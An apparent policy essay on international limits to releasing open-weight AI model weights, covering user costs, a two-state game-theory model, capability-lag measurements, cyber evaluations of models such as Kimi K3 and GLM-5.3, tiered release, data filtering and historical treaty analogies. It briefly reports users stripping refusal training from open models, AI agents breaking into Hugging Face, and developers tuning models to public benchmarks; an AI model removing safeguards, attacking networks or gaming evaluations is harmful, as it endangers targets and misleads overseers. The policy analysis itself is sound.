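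Even users who pay for closed models may benefit from open ones. Michele Catasta, Replit's president, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" on everyone else. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can study and modify open weights more freely.

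A narrow limit could still be expensive for a company that relies on the strongest open models. Suppose a company runs all of its work on open-weight models, and a limit forces it to move the hardest tenth to a closed model at three times the price per token. Its bill would become

0.9 + (0.1 × 3) = 1.2,

or 20 percent more than before. At thirty times the price, the widest gap in the House committees' report, the bill would be 3.9 times as high. The real gap would probably be much smaller for that kind of work, because the strongest open models are not the cheapest. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.

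The burden on users also depends on what an agreement requires. Notice or testing would make them wait briefly for new models, and a fixed delay would make them pay the price difference only until it ended. Existing models would stay available throughout. A permanent ban on releasing frontier weights would burden users far more, because the models they could download would fall further behind the best closed ones.

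Users are politically important because they know what they would lose if release were limited. DoorDash, for example, can compare its bills. But people who would be harmed by a future cyberattack can't lobby because they don't know who they are. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, met Huang on 28 July. He said afterwards that more and more American companies were turning to open source and that he wasn't sure "this is a genie we can put back in the bottle", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models*.

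### Fear of being cut off

A limit that keeps the strongest models closed would make every other country depend on the companies that run them and on those companies' governments. The American restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed the risk of this dependence. The White House then asked OpenAI to delay a broad release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). That same month, the State Department was expanding Pax Silica, its effort to build an American-led bloc for AI and chips. Experts cited in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) thought that deciding on access to advanced models "on the fly" was undermining Washington's efforts to export American AI.

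Downloaded weights are insurance for a government with this fear, so it may oppose a release limit even if it agrees that some open models are dangerous.

A treaty could reduce the fear by making access more predictable than it was in June. If states published the capability threshold and the procedure in advance, a foreign ministry could see which models it could download next year and plan accordingly. A treaty could also let developers transfer restricted weights privately to a foreign government. That would preserve the insurance, but each additional copy would increase the risk of theft, so the parties would probably limit transfers to countries they trusted. Countries excluded from the transfers would have good reason not to join the agreement.

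### Losing ground to a state that keeps publishing

Hedlin argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, or it will cede the global ecosystem to China. The letter's signatories also warned that restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". Lichtenberg pointed out that Xi had used much the same language of openness a week earlier.

The OpenRouter figures support the worry about market share, but American models lead by other measures. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that American models had 81 percent of app downloads in the third quarter of 2026, according to UA.News. In its comparison of American and Chinese AI websites, American models had more than 90 percent of the traffic in August 2025. Programmers who pay for models by the token have moved to Chinese open weights much faster than ordinary people have moved to Chinese apps.

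A state that could lose ground to others has a reason not to limit release alone. Whether it also has a reason to reject a joint limit depends on how much a state could gain by breaking the limit and how much harm the released model would do.

### An example with two states

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Two states, A and B, can each publish the weights of a certain dangerous model. A state that publishes alone gains 4 from new users, influence and sales. If both publish, they split the market and gain 1 each. Any release harms each state by D, because criminals anywhere can download the model. A second release adds no harm, since the criminals already have what they need. If neither state publishes, each gets 0.

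The table gives the result for state A at three levels of harm.

| Harm, D | A publishes alone (4 − D) | Both publish (1 − D) | A holds back while B publishes (−D) | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | −2 | −5 | −6 | 0 |

When D is 0.5, each state does better by publishing, whatever the other does. If both publish, each gets 0.5, compared with 0 if neither does. A treaty against open release would make both worse off, so neither has a reason to sign one.

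When D is 2, both would benefit from a limit, since each gets −1 if both publish and 0 if neither does. But if B complies, A can get 2 by breaking the agreement, and B has the same incentive if A complies. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without some way to punish a breach, both publish and end up at −1.

When D is 6, cheating no longer pays. If B complies, A gets −2 by publishing and 0 by holding back. But if A expects B to publish anyway, A prefers to publish too, because −5 is better than −6. The problem becomes trust. Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will comply. Holding back is then the better choice if

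−6(1 − p) > −2p − 5(1 − p), which means p > 1/3.

At this level of harm, A only needs to think that B has a better than one-in-three chance of complying.

The middle case is less hopeless than it looks, because B would notice A's breach the same day and could publish its own model in response. The threat is believable, since once A has published, B gets −1 by following and −2 by holding back. A would then enjoy the market alone only for a while. If that lasts for a fraction x of the model's useful life, A's total from cheating is

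4x + 1(1 − x) − 2 = 3x − 1,

which is negative when x is below one third. For a model that stays competitive for six months, B would have to respond within two. It could do so only if it had kept a comparable model ready.

The example assumes that both governments know D and agree on it, but they may not. If the United States judges the harm to be 6 and China judges it to be 2, China still sees a gain from cheating, and the United States has reason to expect China to cheat. Huang and Amodei were arguing partly about the size of D. Shared tests could bring the two estimates closer, though they would not by themselves limit anyone's releases.

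### How promotion changes the result

In the example, a limit holds without punishment only if D is greater than 4, the gain from publishing alone. Promotion can raise that gain. Suppose a government subsidises its open-weight developers, encourages companies to build on their models and presents the models to foreign governments as a sign of friendship. Publishing alone might then be worth 6, and the limit would hold without punishment only if D were greater than 6. For a model with a D of 5, cheating would give +1 instead of −1, so a limit that would have held before the promotion would no longer hold.

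A smaller increase means that A needs more confidence in B before it will comply. When D is 6 and the gain from publishing alone is 4, a one-in-three chance that B will comply is enough. If that gain rises to 5, A must think B more likely than not to comply. Promotion can also delay the point at which states want a limit. If publishing together becomes worth 2 to each state instead of 1, they prefer joint release until D exceeds 2.

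Promotion has these effects only if it raises the gain from publishing the dangerous model itself. A grant for a small model that answers questions in Greek, for example, leaves that gain at 4.

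## Can a state promote most open models and still restrict the most dangerous ones?

A government could promote most open-weight models and still agree to keep a few dangerous ones closed. A grant for a small Greek-language model, for example, doesn't make a limit on dangerous models harder to keep, because the limit would never cover that model. This works only while the models the government wants to promote don't overlap with the ones it agrees to restrict. In 2026 the strongest open-weight models were roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so the two groups may soon overlap.

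### Promoting a category and restricting part of it

A state that promotes open-weight models could still accept a limit on the most dangerous ones, because ordinary models already provide most of what governments want, such as cheap access and independence from any one supplier. A capability threshold would leave those models alone and restrict only the ones that could, for example, attack a company's network without human help.

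Governments already make this kind of distinction. The EU imposes stricter requirements on the largest models, and China encourages open source but has drafted a ban on exporting technology for malicious code.

Some benefits of open models come only from those near the top, which weakens a policy of promoting most models and restricting only the most dangerous. Moonshot wins customers abroad, and China wins prestige, because Kimi K3 comes close to the best American models. The White House wants "leading" American open models. If dangerous abilities always rise with a model's general strength, a threshold for restricting release will eventually apply to the models that governments are proudest of.

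### Tiered release

The Centre for Future Generations has the most developed design for separating the most dangerous models from the rest. Özcan and colleagues propose that the more dangerous a model could be, the more evidence of safety its developer should need before opening it. Government AI safety institutes would set the risk thresholds and document the tests, because formal standards bodies such as ISO work too slowly. A developer would then make a "safety case", a structured argument that states its claims about the model and the evidence for each.

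Most models would still be available to everyone. If a model exceeded the threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Other researchers could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous to share in any of these ways.

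The comparison with medical data is limited because a leak from UK Biobank would harm the people whose records it contains, while a leak of dangerous weights could harm anyone. Each copy given to an approved researcher adds another chance of a leak. Sandboxes avoid that risk, but a foreign government using one could still be cut off because someone else runs the model.

### Scheduled releases in exchange for a legal exemption

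The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank that favors free markets, proposes a deal that would both promote open models and require them to be tested. Leading American laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the distillation of their models. The institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting the exemption in exchange for a commitment to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each one passes an independent risk evaluation.

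A testing requirement of this kind would come with more open models, so it might appeal to an administration that in August exempted open-weight developers from testing. Developers could also plan around the schedule, which they can't do while American releases are occasional and voluntary.

Under the Manhattan Institute's plan, each release would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese models and safe enough to publish, without threatening the laboratory's intellectual property. The Institute concedes that the range of suitable models is narrow. In some fields, that range could disappear. If a Chinese developer published a model with cyber abilities that would fail the American evaluation, no American laboratory could match those abilities and still pass. The Institute presents the plan as a way to beat China, but it would be easier to sustain if Chinese developers faced the same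 threshold.

### Shared standards between the United States and China

In The Wire China, Loke and Casper propose starting with a working group of American and Chinese policy and technical experts, advised by leading developers. The group would meet regularly to share concerns and good practice. If that went well, it could write common standards for high-risk open-weight models, and later agree on red lines that applied to closed models too.

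They would begin with open models because researchers anywhere can inspect published weights and check them against a standard. Neither government would have to trust the other or build special facilities. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models this way. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it downloaded the Chinese model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers.

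Inspecting a model after its release can show how far to believe its developer next time, though it can't undo the release. Z.ai had said GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private. If a treaty relied partly on developers' own test results, governments could use comparisons like this to decide which developers to check more closely.

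Sometimes foreign evaluators can also test a model before its weights are public. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 after it launched as a hosted model and published their results four days before Moonshot released the weights. They could run only some of their tests because of the way the model was hosted. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) bases its overall estimate of the model's cyber ability on a single set of 41 tasks. A treaty could make such testing routine by requiring developers to offer a model as a hosted service for a month before publishing its weights. Foreign governments could then run at least basic tests without sending inspectors to developers' laboratories.

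Loke and Casper warn that both governments may be tempted to use safety standards as weapons. A test that failed only Chinese models would look like a weapon, even if its designers could defend it well. There would be less suspicion if the two governments wrote the tests together before anyone knew which models would fail.

### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers measure the capability lag by finding the closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting the months between them. Three organizations did this in 2026, each with a different method.

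Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models using an index that combines results from many public tests. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the best model of any kind was last not clearly better.

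That result depends on what "clearly better" means. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its test results to allow for chance, and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November. But the likely ranges of the two scores overlap heavily, so Epoch's rule might count Kimi as caught up. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

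AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measured only cyber ability. AISI gave models 70 separate tasks, some suited to technically minded beginners and others to experts with ten years' experience. It also ran longer tests on simulated networks. The main one, "The Last Ones", requires a model to complete a 32-step attack on a small corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

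CAISI compares models using item response theory, a statistical method from exam design. The method estimates a model's ability from which tasks it solves and how hard they are, so CAISI can compare models that took partly different tests. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier across five subjects.

The latest figure, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed on 16 October, comes from a separate index of cyber ability. The best open-weight model on that index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

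| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best available on each day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
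| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

### Why the figures differ

Part of the variation comes from the choice of tests. GLM-5.2 did better on separate cyber tasks than on long attacks, which require planning and persistence over many steps. AISI treats the long-attack result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than separate tasks to test models on, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or persistence.

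The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on whether the test is public. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 scored 81. On CAISI's private PortBench, where models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model for tests they have seen, and Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models do so more aggressively. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The four-month average for general ability is therefore probably too low.

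The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows until someone publishes a better open model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and GLM-5.2 matched its cyber ability on 16 June, a little over four months later. On 26 July, the day before Moonshot published Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 was still the strongest open model in cyber, so the lag measured from Opus 4.6's release had grown to about five and a half months.

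It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven in July 2026. But Epoch AI's average for general ability rose from three months in the period up to October 2025 to four in early 2026. Four to eight months is a reasonable working range.

### Did the abilities of April 2026 arrive on time?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described its cyber abilities as "a step up over previous frontier models". If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months, one would match it between 7 August and 7 December.

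Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were the first models to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. By the loosest standard, a single success, an open-weight model has matched them. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, and Moonshot published its weights on 27 July, less than four months after Mythos Preview appeared.

By a stricter standard, Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models, reaching step 17 of 32 on average while they reached 28.5. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, according to a May post by AISI quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The difference was larger on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. UK AISI and CAISI found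 that the most capable models achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation.

An unreliable model can still be dangerous, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 22 attempts is

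1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90.

AISI put the cost of one Opus 4.6 run at about $85, so 22 runs would cost less than $1,900. But the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first few failures might lead someone to block the attacker. Ten attempts is also a small sample, and one success in ten is consistent with a true rate below 1 percent or above 40 percent.

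GLM-5.3 was the next candidate, and Z.ai in effect imposed both a test and a delay on itself. It published the model's test scores but withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline.

Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3 just behind Mythos Preview or about level with it, depending on the starting date. Counting back from 25 August gives late January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced. Counting back from mid-October gives mid-March to mid-April, which includes the announcement.

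On 29 October Epoch AI reported a more worrying result. GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that were public but had not yet reached users in an update. This is easier than finding a new flaw, because a published fix shows where the flaw is. It is still a practical ability, and anyone could now download the model that has it.

Part of what Mythos Preview could do seems to have reached open models on time or early, but no public test by late November showed an open-weight model matching its reliability. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, had warned in June that open models could soon gain similar cyber abilities. AISI was more cautious in July, writing that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open models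 would repeat the recent jump. By 25 November, AISI's blog listed no newer cyber test of an open-weight model. Tencent and Moonshot had meanwhile begun to reduce their new models' ability to attack computers, so a longer lag in cyber abilities may now be partly deliberate.

### What a fixed threshold would restrict over time

Suppose that states had agreed in April 2026 to withhold the weights of any model that could complete "The Last Ones". They would have given up nothing that month, since no open-weight model could do it. By July, the effect would have depended on the success rate that the agreement specified. Moonshot would have had to withhold its flagship if the threshold was one success in ten attempts, but could have released it if the threshold was six in ten.

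The threshold would cover smaller models each year. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the general performance of frontier models within a year. If cyber ability spread at the same pace, some of those small models would complete the attack by spring 2027. The limit would then cover the cheap models that run on a laptop or an office server, which startups, universities and smaller governments most want.

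| Date | Models that could complete the attack | Who would bear the cost of a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | No open-weight developer |
| July to December 2026 | Kimi K3 occasionally; perhaps its strongest rivals | A few leading Chinese developers |
| Spring 2027, if the 2025 pattern holds for cyber | Some models that run on one consumer graphics card | Most open-weight developers and their users |

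A fixed threshold would also make open-weight models fall further behind closed ones. If closed models passed the threshold in April 2026 and kept improving, open-weight models would be at least two years behind in the restricted ability by April 2028, instead of four to eight months.

This pattern makes a threshold easier to agree on than to maintain. Governments could agree while they were giving up almost nothing, but the pressure to leave would rise with each popular model that the limit blocked. In the two-state example, each state would gain more from publishing alone, while the harm stayed the same or fell as defences improved. A treaty that could not adjust might collapse once it began to restrict models.

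### Should the threshold move as defences improve?

The Centre for Future Generations suggests asking whether a model can be released safely "under current conditions". The same model is less dangerous once its likely targets are better protected. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox depended on the delay between a fix becoming public and users receiving it. If browser makers shortened that delay to a few hours, such attacks would be much less useful, and states could reasonably allow the release of models capable of them.

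As AISI points out, the capability lag already gives defenders some time to prepare. A treaty would have to add a delay only if that time was too short. If we assume defenders need six months, a four-month lag would require a two-month delay, and a seven-month lag would require none. A threshold for cyber ability therefore need not keep a model closed for long.

However, the lag helps only defenders who can use the closed models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on the leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack. According to the Manhattan Institute, Hugging Face's staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own servers. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has argued that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight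 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Any agreement that relied on the lag would need to give hospitals and foreign defenders access to strong models during that time.

Someone would also have to decide when defences had improved enough. Özcan and colleagues point to the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly assesses whether new chemistry affects the treaty. A similar board could rerun the threshold test each year against networks with current software and active defenders. A model that failed to break into these networks would fall below the threshold, even if it could have broken into those of two years earlier.

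Moving the threshold has its own drawbacks. Each review would give companies and governments another chance to lobby, and a foreign ministry would find it harder to predict which models it could download next year. Raising the threshold too soon is also harder to undo than keeping it too low. If the board keeps it too low, developers lose a few months of sales but can publish later, whereas weights released too soon stay public for good.

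Cyber and biology therefore need different treatment. Software companies can fix many flaws in weeks, so an annual review of the threshold makes sense for cyber. Vaccines and protective equipment take much longer to develop and distribute, so the threshold for biological weapons should stay where it is until tests show that those defences work. For China's October draft, the ministry plans instead to drop technologies when they are no longer advanced, but an ability can become common long before it becomes safe.

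### Safeguards that survive modification

Developers could avoid much of the conflict if they could remove a dangerous ability from a model and leave the rest. A model could then be among the best in the world at programming or Greek and still fall below a threshold for biological weapons.

Refusal training does not restrict dangerous open models, because users can undo it. The Centre for Future Generations counted thousands of models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Some models have few safeguards to remove; GLM-5.2, for example, refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards.

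Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, because the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, removing text about dangerous biology from the training data of some. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on the dangerous topics and about as well on unrelated ones.

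The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them further on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods. But 300 million tokens is little by the standards of AI training, so the experiment doesn't show that filtering would stop a well-funded group. The models were also far smaller than Kimi K3. And a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or let the model search for it.

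On 26 October 2026, AISI reported less encouraging results from a newer study of filtering in open-weight protein models, which work with protein sequences instead of ordinary text. AISI found the filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Evaluators therefore can't assume that a method that held up in one kind of model will hold up in another.

Filtering is also harder to apply to cyberattacks than to biology. A developer can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data without making the model worse at arithmetic. But finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as writing or repairing one, and a model can work out much of the rest from ordinary code. Removing that ability could make the model worse at the programming that customers pay for.

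Özcan and colleagues list other approaches. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a safeguard hard to remove through further training, and machine unlearning is meant to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. A third method encrypts the parameters so that only people with a key can modify the model. All three are at an early stage, and critics say such methods either damage useful abilities or fail against determined users. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that research on safety tools designed for open-weight models is still scarce.

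The evidence on data filtering is mixed, so a treaty should not let a developer publish a model merely because it filtered the training data. Evaluators could try to restore the missing ability, using a budget the parties had agreed in advance, and compare the result with the threshold. The developer could publish the model if it stayed below the threshold, however strong it was at everything else. Otherwise, the developer would have to keep the whole model closed, even if its government wanted to promote the model's other abilities.

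## Have states restricted technologies they had promoted?

States have agreed to limit technologies that they had promoted or protected, though some of those limits failed. Governments that sold nuclear reactors agreed to hold back the most sensitive equipment. Governments that had defended the makers of ozone-depleting chemicals agreed to cut production by half. The United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but largely gave up. These cases test the premise that a state will not accept limits on a technology it promotes, and they help explain why some limits last.

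### Civil nuclear technology

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful uses. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States helped other countries obtain research reactors, fuel and training. Canada supplied India with a reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water, which that type of reactor needs to run.

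The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 continued to promote peaceful nuclear energy but attached conditions. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and states with the technology promised to help them use it.

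The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required safeguards on nuclear exports but did not discourage suppliers from selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). Such plants can make material for reactors or for bombs. The treaty's export clause also covered equipment but not technical knowledge, and France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty.

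On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the Canadian reactor, and called the test peaceful. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) recounts that American intelligence agencies had not been looking for signs of a test. India had not signed the NPT, so the test did not break it. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had also been "lousy".

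The test sped up a change that had already begun. Two months earlier, a US government committee had proposed talks among suppliers about enrichment and plutonium extraction. Kissinger, who had been dismissive of the NPT, now took up the idea. No supplier wanted to refuse a sale that a competitor would then make, so he arranged secret talks among seven of them: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan.

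American officials thought Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join the group without France. French diplomats feared that other countries would see it as a "cartel" of nuclear powers. Kissinger promised that the group would decide everything by consensus, and France joined. The agreement was weaker as a result. Canada wanted buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities, but France objected, and the United States stayed out of the argument to avoid isolating the French.

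The guidelines of 1975 required IAEA safeguards on a list of exports and called for "restraint" in selling sensitive technology. Suppliers continued to sell reactors, which the guidelines allowed. The guidelines had no legal force, and the suppliers, who became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, stopped meeting in 1978 because they disagreed about what to do next. They resumed only after the Gulf War revealed how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced. The group then adopted the stricter inspection rule, but later made an exception for India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. The former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood points out that the group is still an informal arrangement, not a treaty.

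The suppliers promoted most nuclear technology and restricted the most dangerous part, much as tiered governance would for AI. But their guidelines mainly restricted other countries. The suppliers lost only some sales, and their own nuclear programmes were unaffected. A limit on publishing weights would restrict the developers of the countries that agreed to it.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and were used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays and clean electronics. Several governments had protected the companies that made them, but governments had not promoted CFCs the way France promotes Mistral. The restrictions on CFCs are therefore better evidence about limits on a valuable national industry than on a technology that leaders had championed.

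In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont, an American company with nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, asked for two or three years of further research before any regulation. It warned that industries relying on CFCs employed 200,000 Americans, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). DuPont also promised to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat.

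The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, but the main European governments did not follow. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 percent of the global market as a result. Opponents of release limits predict the same kind of loss for any country that restricts open weights on its own.

The twelve-country European Community led the opposition to an international limit. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later told the Senate that company executives often sat on European delegations. His team found an official Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer (Benedick 2005, in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). Benedick was not a neutral witness, but the two sides' negotiating positions were far apart. By April 1987 the Community was offering a 20 percent cut within six years of the treaty's entry into force, while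 the United States wanted eventually to eliminate most uses, according to the State Department's *U.S. Position Paper, UNEP Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations* (1987).

DuPont had changed sides the previous September. It said publicly that there was still no immediate danger, but that scientists could not identify a safe rate of growth and that a worldwide limit would be prudent. It added that companies could sell substitutes in volume in about five years if they had the right incentives.

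DuPont later said that it had based its policy on science alone. Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to money. CFCs had become barely profitable, and the company expected strict American regulation if it did nothing. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors could make them. Customers would not switch while cheap CFCs remained available, but an international limit would create a market for the substitutes. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that many observers at the time suspected the same motive.

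The chemical accounted for only a small part of a refrigerator's price, which limited the effect of higher chemical prices on users. Assuming, for illustration, that it made up half a percent of the refrigerator's price, a tenfold increase in the chemical's price would make the refrigerator 4.5 percent more expensive.

The Reagan administration was divided. Officials led by the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, questioned the science and wanted a weaker treaty. In May 1987 the president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that a freeze and a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. A further 30 percent cut would save another 78,700 lives and also seemed worthwhile. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) argues that this analysis must have played a major part in Reagan's decision, although Benedick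 gave most of the credit to the secretary of state, George Shultz. On 24 June Reagan approved every position the State Department wanted.

The Montreal Protocol followed in September. It required a 50 percent cut in five CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998 and a freeze on three related chemicals, the halons. Developing countries had ten more years to comply, and the treaty left many of the likely substitutes uncontrolled.

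### Trade measures against outsiders

American negotiators wanted rules that would stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty and give those countries a reason to join. The trade clause, UNEP's *Article 4*, required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Bans on products containing them would come later. The clause also barred parties from subsidising exports of equipment that would help a non-party make the chemicals. A non-party could escape the import bans only by proving that it met the treaty's limits.

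Exporters faced a further penalty, which the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains. The treaty capped each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, a country could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. Suppose a country made 100 tonnes and exported 30. If the buyer had joined the treaty, the exporter's consumption counted as

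100 − 30 = 70 tonnes.

If the buyer had not joined, it counted as 100. Exporters therefore had a reason to press their customers to join.

Financial aid was another incentive, alongside trade measures. Developing countries objected that industrial countries used more than 80 percent of CFCs, and in 1990 the industrial countries agreed to set up a fund to help them. The fund's effect is hard to separate from that of the trade rules.

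The protocol also became stricter as evidence accumulated. In 1988 an international panel confirmed that CFCs were depleting the ozone layer, and the parties later agreed to phase out the original CFCs in industrial countries by the end of 1995. The parties review the controls at least every four years with advice from expert panels, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*.

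The import bans would not work in an AI treaty, because people in member countries could still download weights released in countries that had not joined. The rule on equipment would be easier to adapt. Parties could refuse to sell chips or rent computing power to developers in countries that stayed out, although this would put less pressure on countries that make their own chips, such as China.

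### Encryption

The US government promoted encryption at home while restricting its export. In 1977 it adopted a public cipher, the Data Encryption Standard, which banks and other businesses used to protect their data. But it classified strong encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Officials feared losing the ability to read foreign communications.

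In the early 1990s, American companies could usually export only products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and a 40-bit key has

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²

possible values. A computer can try them all. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one such key in eight days using about 120 workstations. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

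Publication undermined the export controls on encryption. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. The controls did not cover printed books, so when MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, anyone could legally send it overseas. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a printed edition of a later version to recreate the program. Programmers in other countries were also writing their own strong encryption.

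The law was also challenged in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the government told him he needed a licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge, Marilyn Patel, held that source code was speech. On 15 November that year, President Clinton moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department's less strict export rules.

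Patel's ruling may have pushed Clinton to act, as the American news outlet SAN (2026) says, but she did not hold the old licensing rules unconstitutional until December, a few weeks after his order. Software companies had also been pressing for change for years. In August 1997 she held that the new rules were also an unconstitutional restraint on publication, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* says she thought it made little sense to treat electronic publication differently from print.

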